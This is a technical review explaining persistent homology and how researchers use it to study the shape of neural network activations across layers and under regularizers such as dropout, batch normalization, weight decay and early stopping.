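# Topological data analysis of neural network activations, and what it shows about regularization

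## Activations, regularization and persistent homology

Topological data analysis is a branch of applied mathematics that describes the shape of a set of points, such as how many separate clumps they form and whether they close up into rings or surround empty space. Its main tool, persistent homology, counts these features at every distance scale and records the range of scales over which each one lasts. Each layer of a neural network turns every input into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point, and since about 2017 researchers have applied persistent homology to the resulting sets of points. Some of this work concerns regularization, a family of training methods that help a network do well on data it has never seen. The questions are whether two networks that differ only in how they were regularized produce differently shaped sets of points and, if so, whether the difference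 in shape accounts for the difference in performance.

### One table, two objects

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a row of simple units called neurons. Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, a survey of the field, take the fully connected network as their basic case. There a layer receives a list of numbers a from the layer before, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and applies a fixed function φ to every entry:

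a′ = φ(Wa + b)

Training determines W and b. The entries of a′ are the layer's activations, one number per neuron for each input. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, arrange the neurons in a grid and force many of the weights to be equal, but each neuron still outputs one number per input.

An activation matrix contains one layer's activations for several inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. A toy layer with two neurons might give the following matrix for four images.

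| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0 | 0 |
| Image B | 1 | 0 |
| Image C | 1 | 1 |
| Image D | 0 | 1 |

The rows of the table are four points in the plane, the corners of a unit square. These points, one per input, make up the layer's input cloud. The columns are two lists of four numbers, (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), whose correlation is zero. They can be used to build a neuron graph, in which the nodes are neurons and the edge weights express how strongly their activations correlate. The square has a hole in the middle, but the neuron graph has only two nodes, which cannot form a loop whatever their correlation.

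For 10,000 images and a layer of 512 neurons, the input cloud has 10,000 points in 512 dimensions, while the neuron graph has 512 nodes. The two objects also respond to different changes. Rotating the cloud preserves all distances between inputs but mixes the neurons, which generally changes their correlations. Multiplying one neuron's activations by ten stretches the cloud along that neuron's axis but leaves the correlations unchanged. A statement about "the topology of the activations" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the points are inputs or neurons.

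### Four regularizers

A training algorithm adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. A large network can bring this loss close to zero and still answer badly on new examples, which is called overfitting. The generalization gap measures the size of this problem. Ballester and colleagues compute it as test accuracy minus training accuracy, so it is negative for an overfitted network. They describe regularization techniques as "algorithmic tweaks intended to reward models of lower complexity". Two of the four methods below may work in some other way, so regularization here means any change to training meant to make the network do better on unseen data.

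*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) proposed dropout to discourage features that help only in combination with several specific others. Each time a training example passes through the network, dropout switches off each hidden neuron with probability 0.5. Such features become less useful because the others they depend on are often missing. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, the best published result for a standard network without special tricks was 160 errors. Dropout, together with a cap on the size of each neuron's incoming weights, reduced this to about 130, and dropping a random 20% of the pixels as well reduced it to about 110.

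At test time, Hinton and colleagues run the whole network, with outgoing weights halved because twice as many neurons are active. Researchers studying activations should record them from this full network. If dropout stayed on, the same image sent through twice would meet two different random masks. Even if only the recorded layer were masked, the squared distance between the two recordings would on average be half the squared length of the unmasked vector, so two points that should coincide would lie far apart. Independent masks would also distort the neuron graph, because they cut the correlation between any two neurons in the layer to half its value or less. A comparison with an ordinary network would then pick up the randomness of the masks, when the aim is to see how training with dropout changed the weights.

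**Batch normalization.** Here the original aim was speed. Networks usually train on small groups of examples called mini-batches. For each neuron, batch normalization takes the value x that is about to enter φ, subtracts its mean μ over the mini-batch and divides by its standard deviation:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The layer then outputs g·x̂ + s, where the scale g and shift s are learned along with the weights, so training can undo the normalization if that lowers the loss. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) matched the accuracy of an existing image classifier with 14 times fewer training steps, and they reported a regularizing effect that in some cases made dropout unnecessary. During training, the output for one image depends on the other images in its mini-batch. After training, Ioffe and Szegedy replace μ and σ² with fixed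 averages over the training data. Activations must be recorded in this mode, with dropout off, so that they depend only on the input.

**Weight decay.** This method adds to the loss L a penalty on the size of the weights, (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ sets the strength. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate (step size) η, the update becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

so each step shrinks every weight by a small fraction and also moves it downhill on the loss. The classical explanation is that smaller weights mean a simpler function. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, who point to a 1991 paper by Krogh and Hertz as one of the first systematic studies of the method in neural networks, reject that explanation for modern ones. They trained image classifiers with different learning rates and found runs that ended with the same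 weight norm and the same training loss but with different test errors. The norm of the final weights therefore cannot be what decides generalization. They conjecture that weight decay stops the training loss from sinking too far, that this keeps the random noise in the gradient steps alive, and that the noise does the regularizing. If they are right, a change in the shape of the activations under weight decay need not come from small weights as such. It could come from the route that training took.

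In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) note that large-scale pretraining of language models often passes over the data only once, and that weight decay then serves mainly to keep optimization stable. The usual setting is λ = 0.1. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters at various settings and found that values above this default gave better results after further training on specific tasks. One model had its lowest validation loss at 0.1, but its best scores on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning were at 0.3. They also found that weight decay encourages linearly separable representations, meaning activations in which a flat boundary can divide the classes. This finding concerns the geometry of the activations, but linear separability is not itself a topological property.

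*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that dropout hurts performance when a language model is trained on its data only once, and mentions a trend towards leaving it out of large models altogether. Topological findings about dropout are therefore mostly relevant to networks trained on the same data many times.

**Early stopping.** Early stopping changes neither the loss nor the network. It measures error on a validation set at intervals during training, stops when that error no longer falls, and restores the parameters that gave the lowest error. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares the effect to that of a penalty on the weights, since a short training run limits how much the parameters can change. This comparison has firm theoretical support for linear regression. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*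 (2025) cites results showing that the two methods are statistically comparable in that setting, and adds that the theory for classification is less complete. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) examines a more exact prediction, that early stopping acts as a quadratic penalty that depends on the data and weakens as training continues. Early stopping is practical for a topological comparison because a single training run supplies both the regularized and the unregularized network, as the same network at two different times.

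### From points to bars

Separate points have no holes, so counting holes requires first building a shape from the points. The building blocks are simplices. A simplex on one point is the point itself, on two points a line segment, on three a filled triangle, and on four a solid tetrahedron. In general, a simplex on k + 1 points has dimension k. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices that includes all the faces of each simplex in it, so if it contains a triangle, it also contains the triangle's three edges and three corners.

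The Vietoris–Rips complex at threshold t contains every simplex whose points all lie within distance t of one another. At t = 0 it consists of only the points. As t grows, edges appear between nearby points, each triangle fills in as soon as its last edge appears, and eventually all the points belong to one large simplex. No simplex is removed as t increases, so the complexes form a growing sequence, called a filtration.

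Betti numbers count the holes in a complex at one threshold. The first, β0, is the number of connected pieces. The next, β1, is the number of independent loops, and it is computed from cycles and boundaries. A cycle is a set of edges in which every point touches an even number of edges. A boundary is a cycle formed by combining triangles of the complex and cancelling each edge that two of them share. It surrounds no hole, because the triangles fill it. Under addition in which 1 + 1 = 0, the cycles form a vector space and the boundaries form a subspace of it. Subtracting the dimension of the subspace from that of the whole space gives β1. The number of enclosed cavities, β2, is computed the same way, using closed surfaces made of triangles as the cycles and tetrahedra to fill them.

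Persistent homology follows each piece, loop or cavity through the filtration. Each feature appears at some threshold b, its birth, and disappears at a later threshold d, its death, when it merges with an older piece or when simplices fill it in. The list of intervals from b to d is the barcode, and plotting each interval as a point (b, d) gives the persistence diagram. The persistence of a feature is d − b. *A Brief History of Persistence* (Perea, 2018) gives the customary interpretation that long intervals indicate stable features and short ones reflect noise, but this doesn't specify how long an interval must be to count as long.

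The toy layer's four images are few enough to work through by hand. Their rows are the corners of a unit square, so four of the six distances between them are sides of length 1 and the other two are diagonals of length √2, about 1.414.

Below t = 1, the four corners of the square are separate points. At t = 1 all four sides enter. Three of them are enough to connect the points, and the fourth closes a loop. A triangle on three of the corners needs a diagonal, and neither diagonal has entered yet, so nothing fills the loop and β1 equals 1. At t = √2 both diagonals enter, along with all four triangles and the tetrahedron. The six edges now contain three independent cycles, but all three are boundaries, so β1 drops to 0. The four triangles form a closed surface, which the tetrahedron fills at the same moment, so β2 stays at 0 throughout.

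| Threshold | Simplices in the complex | β0 | β1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ t < 1 | 4 points | 4 | 0 |
| 1 ≤ t < √2 | 4 points, 4 edges | 1 | 1 |
| t ≥ √2 | 4 points, 6 edges, 4 triangles, 1 tetrahedron | 1 | 0 |

The barcode has three β0 bars from 0 to 1, a fourth β0 bar that never ends because one piece always remains, and one β1 bar from 1 to √2.

Comparing many networks requires a shorter summary than a barcode. Total persistence is the sum of the lengths of all finite bars. For the square, it is 3 for β0 and √2 − 1, about 0.414, for β1. A Betti curve plots a Betti number against the threshold; the last two columns of the table are the Betti curves of the square. The curve's value at each threshold t is the number of bars that contain t, so the area under the curve, leaving out the infinite bar, equals total persistence. A Betti curve cannot distinguish one lasting loop from a succession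 of short-lived ones. For example, two bars, one from 0 to 1 and the next from 1 to 2, produce the same curve as a single bar from 0 to 2.

### Stability

The stability theorem guarantees that if the distances between the points change only slightly, the ends of the bars in a barcode move only slightly. Comparing networks requires this stability, because retraining a network from another random start, or feeding it slightly noisier images, shifts all its activations a little.

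The exact statement needs two notions of distance. To compare two persistence diagrams, pair each point of one with a point of the other, or else with the diagonal, where b = d and a bar has no length. Find the pairing whose largest displacement, measured in either coordinate, is as small as possible. That displacement is the bottleneck distance. To compare two sets of points, match the points of one with those of the other so that the distances within the sets agree as well as they can; the Gromov–Hausdorff distance is half of the worst remaining disagreement. For Vietoris–Rips barcodes, and for holes of any dimension, *Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (2012) proves that

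bottleneck(D(X), D(Y)) ≤ 2 · GH(X, Y)

where D(X) and D(Y) are the persistence diagrams of the sets X and Y. Suppose X and Y are the input clouds of the same images in two networks, and suppose no distance between two images differs by more than δ from one network to the other. Then the right-hand side is at most δ. No bar end moves by more than δ, and a bar can appear from nothing or vanish only if its length is at most 2δ.

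In the toy example, suppose the activations of image C change from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1). The two sides that meet at C grow to about 1.105 and one diagonal grows to about 1.556, while the other distances do not change. The largest change in any distance is 0.141. The three finite β0 bars end at 1, 1 and 1.105. The loop appears at 1.105 and still disappears at √2, when the unchanged diagonal enters. The largest shift of a bar end is 0.105, which is within the bound.

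The guarantee applies to individual bars but not to their sums. An input cloud of 1,000 images has 999 finite β0 bars, and if they all lengthen or all shorten by δ, total persistence changes by 999δ. A Betti curve can also change sharply, because many bars shorter than 2δ may appear or disappear at once at a given threshold. Two networks can therefore differ greatly in either summary even when every bar has barely moved.

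Some authors also index the filtration by the radius of balls around the points instead of the distance between them, which halves all the numbers. The three finite β0 bars of the square would then end at 0.5, and the loop would last from 0.5 to about 0.707. *An Introduction to Multiparameter Persistence* (2022) states the same theorem without the factor 2 because of such a choice of scale. Bar lengths from two papers can be compared only after checking which convention each paper uses.

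### Why β0 bars are a spanning tree

A spanning tree is a set of edges that joins all the points without forming a loop, and a minimum spanning tree is one with the smallest total length. Kruskal's algorithm, from 1956, finds one by sorting all pairs of points by distance and going through them from shortest to longest, keeping only the edges that join two separate pieces of the graph built so far.

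The Vietoris–Rips filtration adds edges in this same order. When an edge joins two separate pieces, one β0 bar ends at the length of that edge. When an edge falls inside a piece, the number of pieces stays the same. Triangles and larger simplices don't affect β0, because edges already join their corners. So the edges that end a bar are exactly those that Kruskal's algorithm keeps. A cloud of n points starts with n bars, all beginning at 0, as *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024) proves in a lemma. The tree has n − 1 edges, each of which ends one bar, so one bar never ends. *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) states as a theorem that the thresholds at which the finite β0 bars end are the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, repetitions included.

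In the square, the algorithm keeps three sides and discards the fourth, which would close the loop. The choice of side depends on how ties are broken, but the three kept sides always have length 1.

The barcode lists the lengths of the tree's edges but omits which points they connect. Four points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a straight line have three β0 bars ending at 1, just like the square, so only the β1 bar distinguishes the two arrangements. A study that reports β0 alone has in effect measured the distances between neighbouring clusters. Single-linkage clustering, a standard statistical method that repeatedly merges the two closest groups, yields the same numbers, as *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* also points out. β0 results still have value, but distances alone may fully explain findings that are described as topological.

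The equivalence makes β0 fast to compute. For barcodes in general, Perea gives a worst-case running time that grows with the cube of the number of simplices, although computation on real data is usually faster. For a thousand points, computing β0 requires only the 499,500 edges, while finding loops also requires about 166 million triangles. The equivalence also means that total β0 persistence is the total length of the minimum spanning tree. *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2024) uses a weighted version, which raises each length to a power α before adding.

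*Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) notes that the correspondence holds for any connected graph with positive edge weights, not just for points in space, provided that all the nodes are present from the start. Since not every pair of nodes needs an edge, the argument extends to a graph of neurons in which only neighbouring layers connect. A large weight in such a graph often means a strong connection, in which case researchers commonly add the strongest edges first. The filtration then runs from large weights to small, and its β0 bars match the maximum spanning tree.

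### Origins

Leopold Vietoris introduced the Vietoris–Rips complex in the 1920s, when he was looking for a theory of holes for general metric spaces. Perea traces persistence to two independent sources, Patrizio Frosini's 1992 work on size functions and Vanessa Robins's 1999 work on recovering the shape of a dynamical system's attractor from experimental data. Size functions were used to compare shapes in computer vision, and according to *An axiomatic treatment of Persistent Homology* (2024) they coincide with what is now called β0 persistence. In 2000 Herbert Edelsbrunner, David Letscher and Afra Zomorodian published an efficient algorithm for a restricted class of complexes, along with the barcode as a way to draw its output. Around 2005 Zomorodian and Gunnar Carlsson recast the problem as linear algebra, after which a computer could find the barcode of any finite filtration in any dimension.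 David Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and John Harer added the bottleneck distance and a first general stability theorem in 2007.

Topologists first studied neural networks through their outputs. In one of the first studies that Ballester and colleagues list, Monica Bianchini and Franco Scarselli (2014) bounded the Betti numbers of the region of input space that a network assigns to one class. The bounds are too loose for practical use, and they apply to the network's classifications rather than its activations.

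Gebhart and Schrater's *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (2017) was an early topological study of the inside of a network. They wanted to detect adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. For each image they built a graph with neurons as nodes, and weighted each connection by the sending neuron's activation times the connection's learned weight. They took absolute values, reasoning that a large negative signal affects the next layer as much as a large positive one. They then added edges from strongest to weakest and compared the resulting β0 diagrams. On MNIST their detector reached 98% accuracy. Each graph describes a single image and mixes activations with weights, so it is neither an input cloud nor a neuron graph. Ballester and colleagues divide the field into four areas, and by 2023 the largest had become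 work on hidden neurons, their activations and their weights.

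## How the shape of the data changes from layer to layer

A barcode describes one set of points, so researchers follow data through a network by computing a barcode for the input cloud of each layer and comparing them. In the best-known result, the data get simpler with depth, as clumps merge and holes close until each class forms a single blob. A later study of nearly the same data found that complexity can rise from one layer to the next and tends to rise during training. The two groups measured complexity differently, which explains much of the conflict. Anyone comparing networks trained with and without a regularizer also has to choose how to measure it.

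### Recording one layer at a time

Researchers pass a fixed set of inputs through a trained network in test mode. At each layer, from the first to the output, they record the activations as a cloud with one point per input and compute the cloud's Vietoris–Rips barcode. The raw inputs count as layer 0. The inputs usually come from a single class, because a good classifier separates classes, and the gap between them would count as an extra break in the cloud.

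A layer's weights can stretch or shrink the whole cloud of points, so a distance threshold of 1 might join every point in one layer and none in the next. One remedy is to divide all the straight-line (Euclidean) distances in a layer by the largest, which gives every cloud a diameter of 1. Another is to connect each point to its k nearest neighbours and measure the distance between two points as the number of edges on the shortest path between them. Uniform stretching doesn't change this graph distance, but it loses most of the difference between a wide hole and a narrow one, which rescaled Euclidean distance keeps.

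### What a layer can do to a hole

Topologists treat two shapes as the same if there is a homeomorphism between them, which is a continuous map with a continuous inverse. Homeomorphisms leave Betti numbers unchanged (*Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations*, 2022). A layer φ(Wa + b) is continuous for every activation function φ in common use. On a closed and bounded shape, a continuous map that never sends two points to the same place has a continuous inverse. So a layer can change the Betti numbers of such a shape only by merging points.

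The step Wa + b keeps distinct points distinct if the layer has at least as many neurons as the one before it and W has full rank, as almost every matrix does. Tanh and sigmoid also keep distinct points distinct, because they are strictly increasing. ReLU can merge points because it replaces every negative number with 0, so a neuron gives the same output for all points that make its input negative.

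Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the effect with two concentric circles, one for each class. No continuous invertible map of the plane can move the circles so that a straight line separates them. The map (x, y) → (|x|, |y|) makes this possible by folding each circle into a quarter arc, so that a line fits between the two arcs. The fold lowers β1 from 1 to 0 for each circle and is easy to build from ReLU neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They also point out that the circles can be separated without merging any points if they are first lifted into three dimensions. A network can therefore classify the data correctly without simplifying its topology.

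In *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, Beshkov (2025) identifies where a ReLU network can merge distinct inputs. The network divides the input space into convex regions and applies one affine map in each. It can merge points within a region by flattening it into fewer dimensions, or merge points from different regions by making the regions' images overlap. Overlap can also create holes, as when the two ends of a line segment are joined to form a loop, so Betti numbers need not fall with depth.

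All of this concerns the continuous shape from which the inputs come. A barcode depends only on the distances between a finite number of points, and an invertible layer can change those distances a great deal. Suppose the four corners of the unit square from the toy example pass through a further ReLU layer with b = 0 and

W = [ 1  1/2 ; 0  √3/2 ]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The corners move to (0, 0), (1, 0), (1.5, 0.866) and (0.5, 0.866). None of these coordinates is negative, so ReLU changes nothing, and W is invertible. The square has become a rhombus whose four sides and shorter diagonal all have length 1. At t = 1 these five edges enter together, along with the two triangles that fill the rhombus, so β1 is 0 at every threshold. The square's loop bar, which ran from 1 to √2, has disappeared. Yet the layer merged no points, and it would carry the full outline of the square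 to the full outline of the rhombus with the hole intact. More points along the outline would bring the bar back.

Beshkov found the opposite error in small networks he trained to trace curves in the plane from points on a line segment. In one case the two ends of the curve came close without touching, and ordinary persistent homology detected a loop that did not exist.

### Disks, rings and spheres

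Naitzat and colleagues built three datasets so that they would know the data's shape in advance. Each dataset has two classes, arranged so that any boundary between them is complicated.

| Dataset | Class a | Betti numbers of a | Class b | Betti numbers of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-I | 9 disks | (9, 0) | a large disk with 9 holes around them | (1, 9) |
| D-II | 9 solid rings | (9, 9, 0) | 9 solid rings, each linked with one of a | (9, 9, 0) |
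| D-III | 9 hollow spheres | (9, 0, 9) | a larger sphere around each and a ball inside it | (18, 0, 9) |

The networks had four to ten layers, most of them with six to fifty neurons, and used ReLU, tanh or leaky ReLU, defined here as max(x, 0.2x). For each combination, Naitzat and colleagues trained at least 30 networks until they classified every training point correctly and made errors on about 0.01% of new points. The researchers used graph distance, with k = 14 for D-I and k = 35 for the other two datasets, and counted holes at a single threshold of 2.5. Since path lengths are whole numbers, this threshold joins points at most two steps apart. They chose settings that gave the correct Betti numbers at layer 0 and used the same settings for every later layer.

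In a smaller example, a ReLU network with three neurons per layer learned to pick out five disks in a square. From layer 2 to layer 8, β0 of the disks was 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1, 1. The nine disks of D-I followed the same pattern over ten layers. ReLU networks reduced the Betti numbers fastest and tanh networks slowest, and in some tanh networks β0 rose between layers. The loops of the linked rings lasted through more layers than any other feature. A three-neuron layer in the middle of a wider network forced a large drop in the Betti numbers. In shallow networks, most of the drop came in the last few layers.

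The Betti numbers of one class do not measure how it is entangled with the other class. Nine rings have Betti numbers (9, 9, 0) whether or not other rings pass through them. Detecting these links requires another quantity, such as the linking number, which is 1 or −1 for two simply linked loops. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) uses the linking number to analyse ReLU networks with three neurons per layer.

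For real data, Naitzat and colleagues trained networks to tell one handwritten MNIST digit from the other nine, after reducing each image to 50 numbers. The networks had ten layers, with two neurons in the last and ten in each of the others. The table gives β0 + β1 + β2 for the digit 0.

| Activation function, threshold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
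| ReLU, 1.5 | 525 | 199 | 106 | 27 | 13 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU, 1.5 | 525 | 340 | 182 | 108 | 38 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh, 1.5 | 525 | 408 | 356 | 266 | 233 | 145 | 156 | 88 | 30 | 20 | 9 |
| ReLU, 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU, 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh, 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

At threshold 1.5 the decline is large and almost unbroken. At 2.5 the ReLU count falls to 2 and returns to 6, and the tanh count falls to 1 at layer 3 before rising to 14. At 3.5, which the table omits, the digit is a single blob in every layer except the last tanh layer, where the count is 3. The true topology of real data at layer 0 is unknown, so it can't be used to choose the right threshold. Three smaller datasets, on pulsars, forged banknotes and faults in electric motors, showed the same general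 simplification. In the banknote data, the ReLU network merged the genuine notes into one piece, while the tanh network left them in two.

### How much of the decline is topological

Naitzat and colleagues attribute ReLU's advantage to its ability to merge points. Tanh merges no points in exact arithmetic, so they attribute the slower decline in topological complexity with tanh to rounding, because a computer stores tanh values close enough to 1 as exactly 1.

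Neither explanation applies to leaky ReLU. It is strictly increasing, so it merges no points, and it never levels off, so rounding has little effect. Between layers 1 and 9 of the MNIST network, every weight matrix is ten by ten, and almost every such matrix is invertible, so the topology of the underlying shape should stay the same. But the leaky ReLU count at threshold 1.5 falls from 340 to 1. Most of that decline must come from changes in the distances between points, like those that removed the loop from the toy square.

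Beshkov reached a similar conclusion for ReLU networks. He looked for the merged points directly, using a linear program (a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities) to check whether a point in one region of the input space has exactly the same activations as any point in another. He then computed the homology of the original data, treating merged points as a single point, so he didn't need distances in later layers. On smaller samples of D-I, D-II and D-III, he reproduced the fast decline with the original method, but with his own method all the Betti numbers fell much more gradually. In a separate test on nested circles and spheres, points merged only in the last layer, where 25 neurons fed into two.

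His method checks only regions that contain data, so it can miss merges and make the decline look slower than it is. It can also report a merge that never affects the data, because the matching point it finds may lie in the right region but outside the data. Still, his result and the leaky ReLU figures both indicate that the counts at a fixed threshold exaggerate how much topology changes in the early and middle layers.

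Those counts are still a valid description of the cloud. A fall from 340 to 1 means that images of the digit 0 that were separate by this measure have moved closer together. This describes the cloud's geometry rather than its topology, though it might be the more useful fact for comparing regularizers.

### Complexity that rises

Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik (2021), in *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance*, repeated the experiment on nine disks with a different summary. A persistence landscape turns a barcode into a sequence of curves. Each bar from b to d becomes a tent-shaped function

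f(t) = max(0, min(t − b, d − t))

which rises from zero at b to a peak halfway along the bar and returns to zero at d. The first curve, λ₁, takes the height of the tallest tent at each t, the second takes the height of the second tallest, and so on. Unlike barcodes, these curves can be added and averaged, so a researcher can compute the mean landscape of a hundred networks. As their measure of topological complexity, Wheeler and colleagues use the norm

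‖λ‖ = √( Σₖ ∫ λₖ(t)² dt )

The landscape only sorts the tents by height at each t, so the sum of squares over the curves equals the sum of squares over the tents. A tent on a bar of length L contributes L³/12 to the squared norm, which is therefore one twelfth of the sum of the cubed bar lengths. Long bars thus have far more weight than short ones, and one bar of length 0.2 contributes as much as eight bars of length 0.1.

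They trained 100 ReLU networks with ten layers of 15 neurons and an output layer of two, and saved each network as it reached several levels of accuracy on the training data. At every layer they rescaled the cloud to diameter 1 and computed loops for the class that surrounds the disks, which has nine holes. The norm rose at some layers instead of falling steadily through the network, and this effect grew as training accuracy increased. The norms also tended to rise with training overall. The landscapes at 55%, 70%, 85% and 99.999% accuracy all differed from one another, with p-values below 0.02. The test establishes only that the stages of training differ, and the evidence that the norms increase comes from the plots.

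Wheeler and colleagues present the first finding as a contradiction of the earlier work. Several differences in design could produce it.

A network that widens one hole in the data while closing others can look simpler by its Betti number but more complex by its landscape norm. Suppose a layer closes eight of nine equal loops and widens the ninth. The Betti number at a suitable threshold falls from 9 to 1, but the landscape norm rises if the surviving bar becomes more than 2.08 times as long (the cube root of 9).

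The choice of distance also affects the results in the same direction. When the point cloud is rescaled to diameter 1, a hole that grows relative to the rest of the cloud gets a longer bar. Naitzat and colleagues instead use a graph distance that depends only on which points are neighbours, so stretching the cloud without changing any point's neighbours does not change the distances.

The groups also tracked different features of D-I. Naitzat and colleagues plotted the number of pieces formed by the nine disks, while Wheeler and colleagues measured loops in the region around them. Merging the nine disks and closing the nine holes are related, but a classifier need not do both in the same layers.

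On MNIST the gap is even wider. Wheeler and colleagues trained ten seven-layer networks and analysed images of all ten digits at once. They used a variant called local homology, which examines the cloud near a centre and treats everything far away as one point. In their trained networks, the images of each digit gathered along a ray from the origin. Ten such rays, with their far ends treated as one point, form ten paths between the same two points, which makes nine independent loops. A network that sorts the digits more cleanly into rays should therefore score as more complex. Naitzat and colleagues looked at one digit at a time, so their measure could not detect this separation.

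The claim about training doesn't conflict with the earlier paper, which examined only fully trained networks. The claim about layers is consistent with the MNIST table above, which contains several rises. Both studies found that the start and end of a network differ greatly, but they disagree about whether topological complexity falls steadily in between. Computing both summaries from the same saved activations would show how much of that disagreement comes from the choice of summary.

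In *On Characterizing the Evolution of Embedding Space of Neural Networks*, Suresh, Abrol and colleagues (2023) report falling Betti numbers in nine pretrained image networks, including ResNet-152 and VGG-16. This is weaker evidence than the size of the networks suggests, because they measured the pattern inside each image's activations rather than the shape of an input cloud. They treated the activations for each image as a three-dimensional block of numbers, counted the holes in that block and averaged the counts over images. Even by this measure the decline was not steady, partly because layers with more channels (separate grids of neurons) have higher counts.

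### Following a loop between layers

A Betti number of 2 in two successive layers could mean that the same two loops survived or that new ones replaced them. In *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Paluzo-Hidalgo (2025) distinguishes these cases for fully connected networks, also called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). His method first computes an ordinary barcode within each layer, which he calls layer persistence. It then fixes a threshold for each layer and links the resulting complexes with maps. This produces a second barcode, which he calls MLP persistence, that records the layers at which each feature appears and disappears.

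In his example, a sigmoid network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output learned to separate two concentric circles perfectly. At the input, the two loops lasted from 0.12 to 0.72 and from 0.17 to 0.45. In the hidden layer, two loops lasted from 0.18 to 0.43 and from 0.20 to 0.42. According to MLP persistence, only one of the original loops survived, and a new loop replaced the other. Layer persistence alone would suggest that both had survived.

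This exchange must come from the finite sample, the thresholds (0.5 at the input and 0.4 in the hidden layer) and the rule for linking the complexes, not from the circles themselves. A sigmoid layer from two dimensions to three merges no points unless its weight matrix is degenerate, so it maps the two circles to two closed curves. Matching features between layers gives information that Betti numbers do not, but it requires additional choices that can affect the result.

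Paluzo-Hidalgo also applied the method to 2,126 recordings of fetal heart rate and contractions, each described by 21 measurements. In a network with hidden layers of 32, 16, 8 and 4 neurons, the homology changed only within the first three layers. He concluded that the network was larger than necessary and trained another with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons, which reached an accuracy of 0.96. He did not report the larger network's accuracy, so how removing the layers affected accuracy is unknown.

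### A different training method at the same accuracy

The most recent study in this line, *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (Shaw, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses a different kind of network. In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity in the layer below. The network processes an input by adjusting its activities in many small steps to reduce the prediction errors. With the class label held fixed, the same process can run in reverse and generate an input. Shaw, Li and colleagues trained 30 networks per configuration, each with eight hidden layers, on the nine disks of D-I to at least 99.9% test accuracy. They used graph distance with k = 14 and threshold 2.5, as in the original experiment.

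To express the timing of simplification as one number, they average the layers at which the Betti number falls, weighting each layer by the size of its drop:

COM = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Here Δ(ℓ) is the amount by which the value at layer ℓ falls below the lowest value in any earlier layer, and COM stands for centre of mass. In the five-disk example, β0 drops by 1 at layer 3, by 2 at layer 6 and by 1 at layer 7, so COM = (3 + 12 + 7)/4 = 5.5. Rises do not affect COM, so it can show when simplification happened but not whether it was steady. For the tanh network on MNIST at threshold 2.5, COM is 2.0 regardless of the later climb to 14.

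Smaller predictive coding networks simplified the data's shape in earlier layers. The rank correlation between COM and the total number of hidden neurons was 0.76 for ReLU, 0.79 for leaky ReLU and 0.72 for tanh. Among ReLU networks, simplification came about 1.8 layers later for every extra hundred neurons. Networks that simplified later also generated inputs closer to the real data, with a correlation of −0.58 between COM and reconstruction error. Shaw and colleagues suggest that early merging destroys information needed for reconstruction. Network size could account for part of this correlation, since larger networks simplify later and may reconstruct better for other reasons.

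They also trained ordinary networks with the same layer sizes and activation functions to the same accuracy. The predictive coding networks simplified the data later in every configuration, by an average of 3.6 layers out of a possible eight. On MNIST, they switched to Euclidean distance rescaled to diameter 1, and β0 again declined with depth in the predictive coding networks. They used only thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 for that analysis, because the point cloud was mostly fragments below this range and quickly joined into one piece above it.

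The gap of 3.6 layers shows that two networks with the same architecture and accuracy can simplify their data at very different depths, because of how they learn and process inputs. A regularizer also changes how a network learns, so it could plausibly shift COM.

### The missing comparison

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that computes barcodes of input clouds while varying dropout, batch normalization or weight decay. In the nearest comparisons of dropout and batch normalization, *Functional Network* (2022) uses graphs of correlated neurons and *Neural Persistence* (2018) uses the networks' weights, so neither result applies to input clouds.

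The evidence on early stopping is indirect. Wheeler and colleagues saved the same networks at several stages of training, and complexity tended to be lower at the earlier stages. A network stopped early should therefore have a lower landscape norm than the same network trained to the end. But their stages are based on training accuracy, and the fully trained networks on the disk data had a very low generalization error, so stopping them early would have made them worse.

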